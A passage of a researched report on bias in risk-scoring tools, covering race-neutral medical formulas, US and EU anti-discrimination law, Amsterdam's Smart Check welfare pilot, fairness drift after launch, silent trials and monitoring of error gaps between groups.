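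It could get the same result by keeping the blind score and setting the threshold at 15% for men and 25% for women. Recalibrating by group keeps people within each group in the same order, so a single threshold on the recalibrated scores is equivalent to separate thresholds on the original ones. The two methods can still look very different to a judge, because only the single threshold appears to apply the same standard to everyone.

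### Race in kidney, lung, birth and heart formulas

Medicine offers the best evidence on what happens when a tool stops using race, because doctors have removed race from several widely used formulas. Most of these formulas are simple equations rather than AI, but they raise the same problem.

Doctors use creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to estimate how well the kidneys work. The old equations raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%, on the theory that they had more muscle and so produced more creatinine. If a hospital referred patients for a transplant when the estimate fell below 20, a non-Black patient with an estimate of 18 would qualify, but a Black patient with the same blood test would get 18 × 1.16 = 20.9 and have to wait until the disease got worse.

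In 2021, two professional organisations helped develop an equation that estimates kidney function without using race, according to Stanford University's *The Complexities of Race Adjustment in Health Algorithms*. The new equation gave Black patients lower estimates than the old ones had, which made them eligible for treatment sooner. The AMA's *Replacing the faulty formula that led to inequity in kidney care* explains that hospitals must also reassess the transplant waiting times of patients whom the old equations delayed and credit them for the lost time. However, a new equation doesn't guarantee better care, as Stanford researchers argue in *Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough*, their study of its effects.

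The race correction for lung function is much older. In the nineteenth century Samuel Cartwright, a plantation physician, measured lower lung capacity in enslaved Black people than in free white people and took this as evidence that Black people were fit for slavery. A 1974 study of asbestos workers reported a 13% difference in lung function between Black and white men without properly accounting for their living conditions. Manufacturers then built versions of that figure into the software of lung-testing machines around the world.

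These machines compare the amount of air a patient breathes out with a reference value for healthy people of the same age, height and sex. Suppose the reference is 4 litres for a white patient and 13% less, or 3.48 litres, for a Black patient, and doctors investigate anyone below 80% of the reference. A Black patient who breathes out 2.9 litres is at 83%, so the result looks normal. Against the white reference, the same result would be 73%, low enough for doctors to investigate.

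In 2023, European and American lung specialists endorsed equations that average across groups. If the average in the example is 3.74 litres, the Black patient falls to 78% and is investigated. But a white patient who breathes out 3.1 litres rises from 78% to 83% and is no longer investigated. The average is a compromise, and comparing everyone with the higher reference would make more sense if poor living conditions caused the whole difference between groups.

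The estimated effects of the real change go in the same direction. Horsfall and colleagues cite a study in which eligibility for compensation for damaged lungs doubled among Black adults and fell by 25% among white adults. Waiting times for lung transplants would fall by 4.3 days for Black and Asian candidates and rise by 1.1 days for Hispanic and white candidates.

Obstetricians used a calculator to estimate a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean. The old version gave Black and Hispanic women a 20 percent lower chance than white women, according to NYU Langone, a New York health system that now uses a version without race. Removing race raised these women's predicted chances. A low estimate could steer a woman towards another caesarean, which is more likely to cause complications. Horsfall and colleagues conclude that the new equations for lung function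 and births show promise of being fairer without losing accuracy.

Changing the birth calculator may not change the advice women receive, though. According to the Digital Medicine Society, hospitals in a New York City coalition reviewed their use of the calculator and reported that staff rarely used it, but that race often influenced how they counselled women anyway.

An older heart-risk calculator, by contrast, gave Black patients a higher risk than others with the same risk factors. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* warned that this could lead doctors to overprescribe statins to Black patients. Removing race from such a formula lowers their estimated risk relative to everyone else's. That helps patients who don't need statins but could harm any whose risk is higher for reasons the formula doesn't measure.

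In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor welcomes the replacement, a set of equations called PREVENT that leaves race out. The doctor had found it hard to locate race in patients' records and to explain in short appointments why it mattered. Using PREVENT became the norm in March 2026.

### When removing race does harm

A lower lung reading helps some patients get support but can keep others from having surgery or getting a job. Horsfall and colleagues describe a study in which American surgeons considered hypothetical patients with lung cancer. Switching to the race-neutral equations reduced the share of Black patients whom the surgeons would refer for an operation from 79% to 53%. Another study estimated that, after the switch, more Black adults and fewer white adults would fail the lung tests required for jobs such as firefighting.

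The patients' lungs are the same under either equation, so the surgeons were reacting to a new percentage. Whether the change harms patients depends on which percentage better predicts who will survive surgery. If the old one does, surgeons who use the new equation need a different threshold for operating. The experiment used invented cases, so it doesn't show how many real patients have missed out on an operation because of the new equation.

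Leaving race or sex out of a tool's inputs can also make its predictions worse for some groups, as women's COMPAS scores suggest. Omitting race could have this effect if, for example, doctors recorded family illness less completely for Black patients, because a blank entry would then be weaker evidence of no family illness for them than for other patients.

Better data can sometimes reduce the problem without settling whether a tool should use race. A 2018 revision of an American heart-risk equation used more diverse records and was significantly more accurate, especially for Black patients. According to a later study cited by Horsfall and colleagues, the revision also narrowed the difference in statin recommendations between Black and white patients.

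In 2024, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality reviewed the evidence and concluded that the effect of removing race depends heavily on the tool and its purpose. It also called for less simulation and more direct observation of what happens to patients. A panel of 14 experts and other stakeholders later warned against removing race before checking the consequences. According to the panel's guidance, the main concern with a tool that helps a patient choose a treatment is whether the prediction is accurate for that patient's group, but when a tool rations transplants, even accurate predictions may lead to an unfair distribution of organs.

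Even so, a growing number of specialties and institutions have given up race-based tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a review published in November. Progress has been uneven. The trade magazine For The Record cites a study that identified 48 clinical calculators, of which developers had changed only seven to exclude race. In the first two years of New York City's programme, seven health systems stopped adjusting for race in one of the city's three priority formulas, according to the NYC Health Department. Hospitals around Philadelphia have gone further and made four tools race-neutral, including the guidelines for anaemia in pregnancy, according to Temple Health.

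### Unequal treatment and unequal effects in US law

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race, even without hostility. Disparate impact means that a rule that ignores race still falls more heavily on one group without a good enough reason. A hospital that sets a tool's threshold by race could face a claim of disparate treatment. If it instead keeps a tool that ignores race but misses more Black patients, it could face a claim of disparate impact wherever the law still recognises one.

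The main law for schools, hospitals and agencies that receive federal money is Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. Federal agencies had their own regulations against disparate impact, but the court decided that private individuals could not sue to enforce them, which left enforcement to the agencies.

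They have now stopped. The April 2025 executive order made it federal policy to end disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The Department of Justice removed this liability from its Title VI regulations in December 2025, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Education (2026) did the same in July 2026. An executive order can't repeal a statute, and some laws, such as the Fair Housing Act, still recognise disparate impact.

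The Department of Justice argues that the old rules, which were meant to prevent discrimination, pushed institutions into it. To avoid liability for an unintended racial gap in outcomes, it says, an institution had to measure outcomes by race and might then treat people differently by race to close the gap. The director of the HHS civil rights office similarly promised not to make hospitals "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic".

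Critics think the change removes an important protection. The National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, says that disparate-impact rules let communities challenge barriers that look neutral. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025) calls the immediate effect of the Justice Department's rule more academic than practical, since private individuals already couldn't sue and the department had stopped bringing such cases. But agency enforcement was the only remaining way to pursue disparate-impact claims under Title VI, so a patient whom a race-blind algorithm overlooks now has to show that someone intended to discriminate.

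None of this bans an audit. HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates intentional discrimination. A hospital therefore has a reason to know its own error rates. It also has a reason to act on them, because ignoring a large known gap could look worse to an investigator than never having found one. (That is an inference from the policy, and HHS has not said how it would treat such a case.)

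The July HHS rule also affects remedies more directly. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), it deleted a provision that let institutions give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately. That provision was about the closest the regulations came to permitting a lower threshold for an underserved group. HHS issued the rule without inviting public comment, which may give opponents grounds to challenge it.

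When a public body treats people differently by race, the Constitution requires it to pass strict scrutiny. It must show a compelling reason and that its use of race is narrowly tailored to that reason. Title VI applies essentially the same standard to private institutions that take federal money, and few policies meet it. Courts use a less demanding test for sex, and the federal law on age discrimination allows some age distinctions that a programme needs to operate normally. A hospital therefore has more room to adjust a tool by sex or age than by race.

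### The federal rule for health-care tools

Hospitals have a more specific duty under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bars discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health care. A regulation issued in 2024, § 92.210, applies this to what it calls patient care decision support tools. As the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, sets out, a hospital must do three things:

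1. It must not discriminate through its use of such tools.
2. It must make reasonable efforts to identify the tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input.
3. For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The HHS (2024) definition covers AI, simple formulas and paper flowcharts if they support clinical decisions. It also covers tools that insurers use to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, but not billing, scheduling or fraud detection tools that are unrelated to clinical decisions. HHS gave the old kidney equation as an example of a tool based on discriminatory assumptions.

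The rule does not ban race or sex as an input. The duty to look for risky tools has a gap, because it depends on the inputs and not on the results. A model that used only postcodes and past appointments would not trigger the duty, however badly it worked for Black patients. The algorithm that predicted costs didn't use race, but it did use age and sex, so a hospital would probably have to identify it. The duty to reduce discrimination from its use is worded broadly enough to cover race as well.

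The "reasonable effort" standard is vague. According to the National Law Review, HHS looks at whether a hospital has a process for evaluating its tools, such as asking the developer for information, reading medical journals or reviewing complaints. HHS prescribes no particular remedy. It also decided not to make hospitals tell patients which tools they use, because the tools may change often and notifying patients costs money.

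The rule remains in force. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulation, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health* (2026) confirms that everything else still applies, and it does not list § 92.210 among the affected provisions. In a June 2026 statement, HHS promised to keep enforcing the protections for race, age, disability and the remaining forms of sex discrimination. How actively it will do so is less certain. In May 2025, when the duties to identify and reduce risks were about to take effect, the American College of Radiology noted that HHS had removed several online compliance resources and that its intentions had become less clear.

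It is also unclear whether Section 1557 still covers unintended racial gaps, and a court would have to decide. Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI of the 1964 Civil Rights*, an opinion article, argues that Congress modelled Section 1557 on laws that prohibit disparate impact. LeadingAge points out that the July rule changed only the Title VI regulations. But the Section 1557 regulation requires hospitals to follow those regulations, so deleting a prohibition from them may weaken it too. The separate ban in § 92.210 doesn't specify whether discrimination has to be intentional.

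The uncertainty matters most for tools that do not use race or sex. A formula that changes a patient's result because she is Black treats her differently by race, so the retreat from disparate impact does little to protect it from legal challenge.

### Schools, public agencies and state law

Schools have no federal equivalent of § 92.210. When the Department of Education ended disparate-impact liability, it argued that the old rules let demographic data alone prove a violation and so pressured schools to consider race in discipline. Under the new rule, a dropout model would not violate Title VI just because it misses Black students more often than others.

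In December 2026 the department also withdrew its Biden-era guidance on AI bias in schools, one of more than 100 documents it scrapped (Klein, 2026, *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*). Guidance explains how an agency interprets the law and does not create new duties, so schools are still barred from intentionally discriminating through software. But they no longer have the department's explanation of how that might happen.

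State law can be stricter, both about discriminatory effects and about preferential treatment. California's Government Code bars discrimination in programmes that the state runs or funds, and the state's regulations extend this to practices with a discriminatory effect. Since January 2025, another California law has required health insurers that review treatment requests with AI to consider each patient's own medical history and to avoid discriminating directly or indirectly. These laws give an institution good reason to audit its tools. But California's constitution has prohibited preferential treatment by race or sex in public education since 1996. A public college there would be taking a serious legal risk if it lowered its threshold for one racial group to offer those students more help.

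### The European Union

European law puts more weight on checking for bias. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes many systems in education and public services as high-risk, including AI that decides admissions, evaluates learning outcomes, or helps a public authority grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. A dropout warning that only prompts a call from an adviser may not count as high-risk, depending on how the college uses it.

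Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Before first using such a system, public bodies must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights.

To check for racial bias, a developer needs data on race, which EU privacy law treats as especially sensitive, unlike data on sex or age. The AI Act therefore lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, but only when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, such as synthetic or anonymous records, would not work. They must restrict access to the data, must not pass it to others, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the storage period ends.

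This permission suits audits, reweighting and training constraints, which need sensitive data only while a developer builds or checks the tool. It fits group thresholds poorly, because an institution that uses them has to know the race of every new applicant and would need another legal basis for collecting that information.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and extending the permission to use sensitive data to other AI systems. Institutions can check the current version of the Act to see whether the original date still applies.

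EU equality law prohibits direct discrimination. It also prohibits neutral rules that put a racial group at a particular disadvantage, unless the institution can show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. US agencies have abandoned this second protection under Title VI. EU law also allows some positive action for disadvantaged groups. In cases about jobs, the EU's Court of Justice accepted a preference for equally qualified women that left room for exceptions, but rejected one that was automatic and unconditional. A group threshold in software is usually automatic, so an institution can't assume the court would accept it.

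### Which remedies the law favours

The same remedy can be safe in one place and risky in another. The table covers race, where the rules are strictest.

| Remedy | Rules that favour it | Rules that endanger it | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits by group | Section 1557; the AI Act's duty to look for bias | EU limits on sensitive data | How much checking Section 1557 requires |
| Removing race as an input | Title VI; Section 1557 | Section 1557, if the change makes care worse for one group | Whether better predictions can justify keeping race |
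| Reweighting and training constraints | The AI Act's permission to correct bias | Title VI and strict scrutiny, if a court objects to the use of race in training | Whether a blind tool trained this way treats anyone differently by race |
| Recalibration by group | Section 1557's duty to reduce risk | Title VI and strict scrutiny, because the tool needs each person's race | Whether equal accuracy is a compelling reason |
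| Group thresholds | EU rules on positive action, within limits | Title VI and strict scrutiny; California's ban on preferences in public education | Whether medical need could ever justify them |
| Changing the label | Section 1557; EU equality law | Title VI, if the aim is to change the racial mix | Whether that aim is enough to make a neutral label unlawful |

Changing the label is probably the legally safest way to correct a biased tool in the United States. A hospital that replaces predicted cost with the number of chronic conditions applies the same measure to every patient and can defend the change on medical grounds. Some risk remains because the Department of Justice has begun to pursue what Dorsey & Whitney call novel theories of discrimination through "proxies". A hospital that tried many labels and kept the one that selected the most Black patients would be in a weaker legal position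 than one that chose the best measure of need.

Reweighting and training constraints are harder to classify. The developer uses race during training, but the finished tool can give two people with the same records the same score whatever their race. One could argue that nobody is treated differently, or that the developer deliberately changed the scores to alter racial outcomes. The Supreme Court has not ruled on this kind of training.

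Setting different thresholds by race carries the greatest legal risk. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly forbids employers to use different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests. Title VI has no such clause, so a hospital could argue that a lower threshold for one group corrects a known error in the score and gives nobody an advantage. The hospital would also have to show that no race-neutral method would work as well, which would be difficult if retraining on local records or choosing a better label also narrowed the gap.

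The New York hospitals that tested threshold adjustment applied it by race and ethnicity in their asthma model and by type of insurance in their readmission model. The statistical method was the same, but federal civil rights law does not protect people by type of insurance. The readmission thresholds would therefore be much easier to defend, unless someone could show that the hospitals had chosen insurance as a stand-in for race.

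## Whether a corrected model stays fair in use

Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from records of past decisions. Gadhoumi and colleagues report that 30 of the 35 health-care studies in their June 2026 review described their remedy as successful, but none had tried it in a real clinic. Each study set its own standard of success, and none asked patients or staff how large a reduction in bias would matter to them. The reviewers suspect that failures often go unpublished. Their tally is also rough, because they counted the study of the US cost algorithm among those with no effect, although the new label there made a large difference.

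The search for that review ended in November 2022. For *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues (2026) searched up to October 2024 and included 16 studies. Five went beyond preliminary technical tests, mostly by using data from other hospitals. None tested its remedy in live use while tracking fairness over time. Trials from the past two years could have changed this.

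There is some evidence from real use that a risk score can narrow a gap between groups when the people it flags get help. *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows* cites a study by Tarabichi and colleagues in which staff phoned patients whom a model expected to miss appointments. Fewer patients missed them, and the racial gap shrank, mostly because access improved for Black patients. This is evidence that the phone calls helped, but it doesn't show whether correcting a biased model would have helped further. The most detailed public record on that question comes from a welfare office in Amsterdam.

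### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Caseworkers had been making that choice. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced, and they found nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigated. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

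The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as total assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It chose a type of model whose scores are relatively easy to explain. Any application that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

The training data for Amsterdam's welfare model came from 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

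Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, obtained these results for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Wrongly flagged people, out of everyone in the group | 17.68% | 13.70% |

The city supplied results for three datasets, and Lighthouse Reports does not say which one these figures describe. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones were worth investigating. Rates that high fit the training and test records much better than they fit ordinary applications. But the ratio between the two figures in the last row, 1.29, also matches a gap the journalists report for a later set of real applications, so it remains uncertain which dataset was used.

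Which group fared worse under the model depends on the measure. Honest non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be flagged than honest Dutch applicants, but flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. As with COMPAS, the groups' different base rates make this conflict unavoidable.

The city chose to equalize the measure in the last row, which it called the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It argued that the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency. However, the false positive share divides the number of needless investigations by everyone in the group, including people who did need investigating. The model treated non-Dutch applicants 29% worse by this measure, but 70% worse by the false positive rate, which divides by honest applicants only.

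Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, and applicants with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

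The city then reweighted the training data by nationality. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had been worth investigating and less to non-Western ones, and did the reverse for applicants who had not been worth investigating. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

Reweighting widened other gaps. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap grew too. The city later said that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned that correcting for migration background could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as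 migrant women.

In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and advocates had asked the city to abandon the experiment. It considered the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead with a pilot in 2023 and scored nearly 1,600 live applications. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry for the tool in the Dutch Algorithm Register, dates it from April to July.) One employee checked whether each flagged application merited investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

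In the pilot, the bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations rose, but the chance of an investigation finding a problem hardly changed. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023. It had spent an estimated €500,000 on the project and €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

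### Why the bias may have reversed

The extra investigations are the easiest part to explain. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, because the training data contained far more problem cases than real life does. Suppose half of the training cases and 7% of real applicants were worth investigating, and the two sets of people were otherwise alike. The true risk of an applicant at the threshold can then be worked out from the odds:

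1. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27.
2. The overall odds are 1 in the training data and 0.07 / 0.93, or 0.075, among real applicants.
3. The applicant's real odds are therefore 1.27 × 0.075, or about 0.096, which is a risk of about 9%.

The city would have been investigating people with a 9% risk as if their risk were 56%. A higher threshold could have fixed this, but the wrong threshold doesn't explain why the bias changed direction.

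The reweighting may have gone too far. Records of past investigations are selective, so differences between nationalities in them may not hold among ordinary applicants. If the records exaggerate a difference, weights that remove it would make the model too harsh on Western applicants. But the reweighted model seemed balanced on the applications from 2021–22, which also came from ordinary applicants. This explanation therefore only works if applicants had changed by the summer of 2023, which is possible because the earlier applications date from the pandemic.

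Ionescu and colleagues think reweighting may be effective when there is evidence that a tool flags one group too often and another too rarely. Amsterdam had good evidence only of the first problem, because its experts re-examined only the applications the model had flagged.

The investigators' judgement could also have contributed. Both caseworkers and the model in the pilot wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. If investigators cleared those two groups more readily, any method of choosing cases would seem biased against them. But the first model showed the opposite pattern when experts checked its flags, so this can't be the whole explanation.

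Some of the reversal could be chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 98 of the women and 80 of the men. That is 22% more women than men, but the gap between the two error rates is only about 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3. The same 22% difference would be more convincing if the model had wrongly flagged a larger share of both groups.

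The data have other limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals. The city could not recreate its original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its bias report but led to the same conclusions. The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center story describes a parallel human review, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, which ruled out a direct comparison.

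Ending the pilot protected applicants from a model that had failed its test, but the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". The official who ended the pilot said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

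### What can change after launch

A model can become less fair even if nobody alters it. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, call this fairness drift. They trained models to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, using operations performed at US veterans' hospitals in 2013. They then tested the models on operations from each quarter between 2014 and 2023. The study covered 1.7 million operations in all.

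The pneumonia model lost accuracy for both Black and white patients, but faster for Black patients. In all three models, the gap in accuracy between women and men also grew. The mix of patients had changed over the decade. For example, women's share of operations rose from 7.6% to 11.5%.

The researchers also tested a second version of each model, which they recalibrated whenever its scores drifted too far from actual outcomes in the whole population. This happened twice for the model of deaths, four times for pneumonia and six times for readmissions. The updates had mixed effects on fairness:

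- For readmissions, they brought the accuracy gap between women and men back to about its original size.
- For deaths, they slowed the growth of that gap.
- For pneumonia, they didn't affect it. They made the model more accurate for both Black and white patients, but the racial gap remained.

The original pneumonia model became less well calibrated for men and stayed about the same for women, so the gap between them narrowed. Updating the model improved calibration more for men and kept the gap wider. A hospital that watched only the gap would have preferred the original model, even though its calibration was getting worse. The study used past records and models without any fairness correction, so it shows that gaps can change over time but not how long a correction lasts.

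Change can also be sudden. Early in the covid pandemic, alerts from a sepsis model rose by 43%, and Davis and colleagues note that the model was temporarily switched off.

Institutions also move thresholds, often because staffing has changed. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* examines a model that predicts missed primary-care appointments. Using it to choose whom to contact was modestly better than contacting everyone or nobody, but only at thresholds between 20% and 30%. Depending on the threshold, patients from some racial and ethnic groups could miss out on a call. A clinic that raises its threshold during a staff shortage therefore needs to check again whether any group is missing out. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, a study of models that predict prolonged opioid use, reports that using a model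 on a new population can have a similar effect even if the threshold stays the same.

Gaps sometimes shrink for reasons nobody can identify. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona's public employment agency, where analysts use a vendor's search platform to draw up shortlists for employers. Between 2017 and 2022, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points to 1.3. The analysts kept no record of their search terms, and the vendor did not disclose how it matched or ranked candidates, so the audit could not separate the platform's effect from the analysts'. Overall results for men and women were nearly equal across the five years, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women were shortlisted 79% as often as men.

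### Whether staff correct a biased recommendation

Evidence is mixed on whether having a person make the final decision keeps a biased score from doing much harm, as officials often argue. It depends on how people use the score. Amsterdam wrote work instructions and trained employees to stop them from trusting Smart Check too much. In the experiment described earlier, seeing a risk score made judges harsher on poorer defendants.

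*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters' choices were fairer than an AI's recommendations. On a measure of gender fairness where higher is better, the recommendations scored at most 0.699. Recruiters' choices scored 0.791 when they picked from those recommendations and 0.813 when they searched without seeing any. The fairest choices came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched for themselves. However, these recruiters may have been filling different jobs from those who skipped the recommendations, so the combination may not have caused the improvement.

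Advice can also change how much evidence people require. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants who saw AI recommendations became readier to say yes than those who did not, although their overall accuracy stayed the same. Their standard also shifted as they gained experience with the system. If a fraud model flags one group more often, officials who lower their standard whenever they see a flag would confirm more weak cases in that group. An institution that checked only its officials' overall accuracy could miss this. (The experiment did not test for such a difference between groups.)

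Warning people about bias may help. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes a parole experiment in which participants received biased recommendations, and explanations about fairness led them to make fairer decisions. The researchers invented both the recommendations and the explanations to control the size and direction of the bias. They caution that a real, accurate system might persuade people differently.

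Clinicians' everyday responses to alerts are more reassuring. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* compared how primary-care clinicians in one health system responded to alerts about different patients. Responses differed modestly by patients' race, but the differences shrank after accounting for the type of alert and the clinician. The kind of visit and the time of day mattered more than race. However, some groups of patients triggered more alerts than others, so equal responses to each alert could still produce unequal care.

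### Silent trials and staged release

A hospital can find some of these problems before a model affects anyone by running a silent trial. The model scores real patients as they arrive, but clinicians don't see the scores. The hospital then compares the scores with what happened to the patients.

*The silent trial* describes a model that identifies blocked kidneys in infants. It had an AUC of 0.90 in development and 0.50 in its first silent trial, no better than guessing. The new patients had a different mix of ages and of left and right kidneys, and the format of the images had changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the AUC rose to 0.85–0.91 in two further silent datasets.

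Gadhoumi and colleagues describe how Duke Health, a US health system, puts a silent trial into a longer sequence:

1. Developers build the model and test it on past records.
2. The model runs silently on current patients.
3. A small group of staff uses it, and the hospital compares the results with its existing practice.
4. The hospital releases it widely and keeps monitoring it.

The third step is necessary because a silent trial can't show how staff will respond. Amsterdam's test on applications from 2021–22 was similar to a silent trial, since its results had no consequences for applicants. The reweighted model looked fair in that test, and the new gaps appeared only in the live pilot.

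Health care has no formal guidance on how to run a silent trial, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals oversee models after building them. Small groups are again a problem, because a trial may last only a few weeks and include too few of their members to show whether the model treats them fairly.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested a new version of a commercial sepsis model on current patients at several sites and compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity. The model's performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and the researchers found no major departures from that pattern. But most of its alerts were false alarms, even when the researchers silenced repeat alerts for eight hours, and false alarms can waste a lot of nurses' time.

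Once staff act on a tool's scores, its accuracy is harder to judge from outcomes. Suppose a hospital flags 100 patients in each of two groups, and 60 in each would be readmitted without extra care. The care prevents 30 readmissions in group A and 10 in group B, so the hospital records 30 in A and 50 in B. The tool appears less precise in A, but its predictions were equally good for both groups and the care worked better in A. Flagging fewer patients in A to correct this apparent bias would take help away from the group that benefits more.

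A simple comparison of results before and after launch has a similar weakness, because other things may have changed at the same time. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* recommends randomised evaluations. A hospital that plans a staged release could choose at random which wards start first and compare how much patients in each group benefit.

### An alarm for a growing gap

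After launch, the institution can calculate error rates for each group every month, but a single month's figures vary by chance. A running total called CUSUM (cumulative sum) can help detect a lasting change in the gap between groups. Each month, the gap is compared with a baseline, which is its usual size plus a small allowance. The total rises by the amount the gap is above the baseline or falls by the amount it is below, though never below zero. An alarm sounds when the total passes a preset limit.

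For example, suppose the usual gap in false negative rates is 3 percentage points, the allowance is 1 point and the limit is 5. If the gap is 5, 4, 6 and 7 points in four successive months, the monitor adds 1, 0, 2 and 3. The total reaches 6 in the fourth month and triggers the alarm. A single month with an 8-point gap would add only 4, which is too little to trigger it.

The alarm's limit is hard to set. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested this kind of alarm on artificial patients with 16 diseases. False alarms and missed changes depended much more on which random set of patients the researchers had generated than on the disease. A limit that worked for one set therefore did not reliably work for another, and a hospital that copies its limit from elsewhere could get constant alarms or none. Roy and colleagues also point out that an audit may find no gap because none exists,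 because the group is too small to reveal one, or because the auditor looked at the wrong inputs.

Someone also has to decide in advance how to respond to an alarm. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* leaves open whether and when a change in fairness should make a hospital pause a tool. That probably depends on what would happen without the tool. Pausing a fraud flag spares people investigations, while pausing a sepsis alert could delay treatment for everyone.

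### Who does the checking

At UC Davis Health in California, a team of specialists in population health, equity and information technology spent two years developing a way to check the health system's models. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes its first use, on a model that finds patients who may need a care manager. The team compared predicted and actual hospital visits for 114,311 patients. The model underestimated risk for several groups, including Black and Hispanic patients, relative to white patients, and for people in the least healthy neighbourhoods relative to those in the healthiest.

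The hospital kept its threshold, partly because staff could not contact more people and partly because the team thought the threshold reduced bias for some groups. It changed the outreach instead. Staff tried calling at different times of the month, and managers trained them to record data more consistently. Care managers still decide whom to enrol, and an institution-wide oversight committee receives reports on the model's performance. Gupta and colleagues say that a part-time statistician can do the analysis, even for a vendor's model. They did not report a new test after the changes, so it isn't clear whether the gaps narrowed.

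In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, Runquist (2026) assigns more of the responsibility to the executives who decide which tools to buy, because they have the most direct influence. The article provides a pre-purchase checklist, sample contract clauses and a tiered approach for small hospitals. Contracts matter because a hospital can't monitor what a vendor refuses to disclose.

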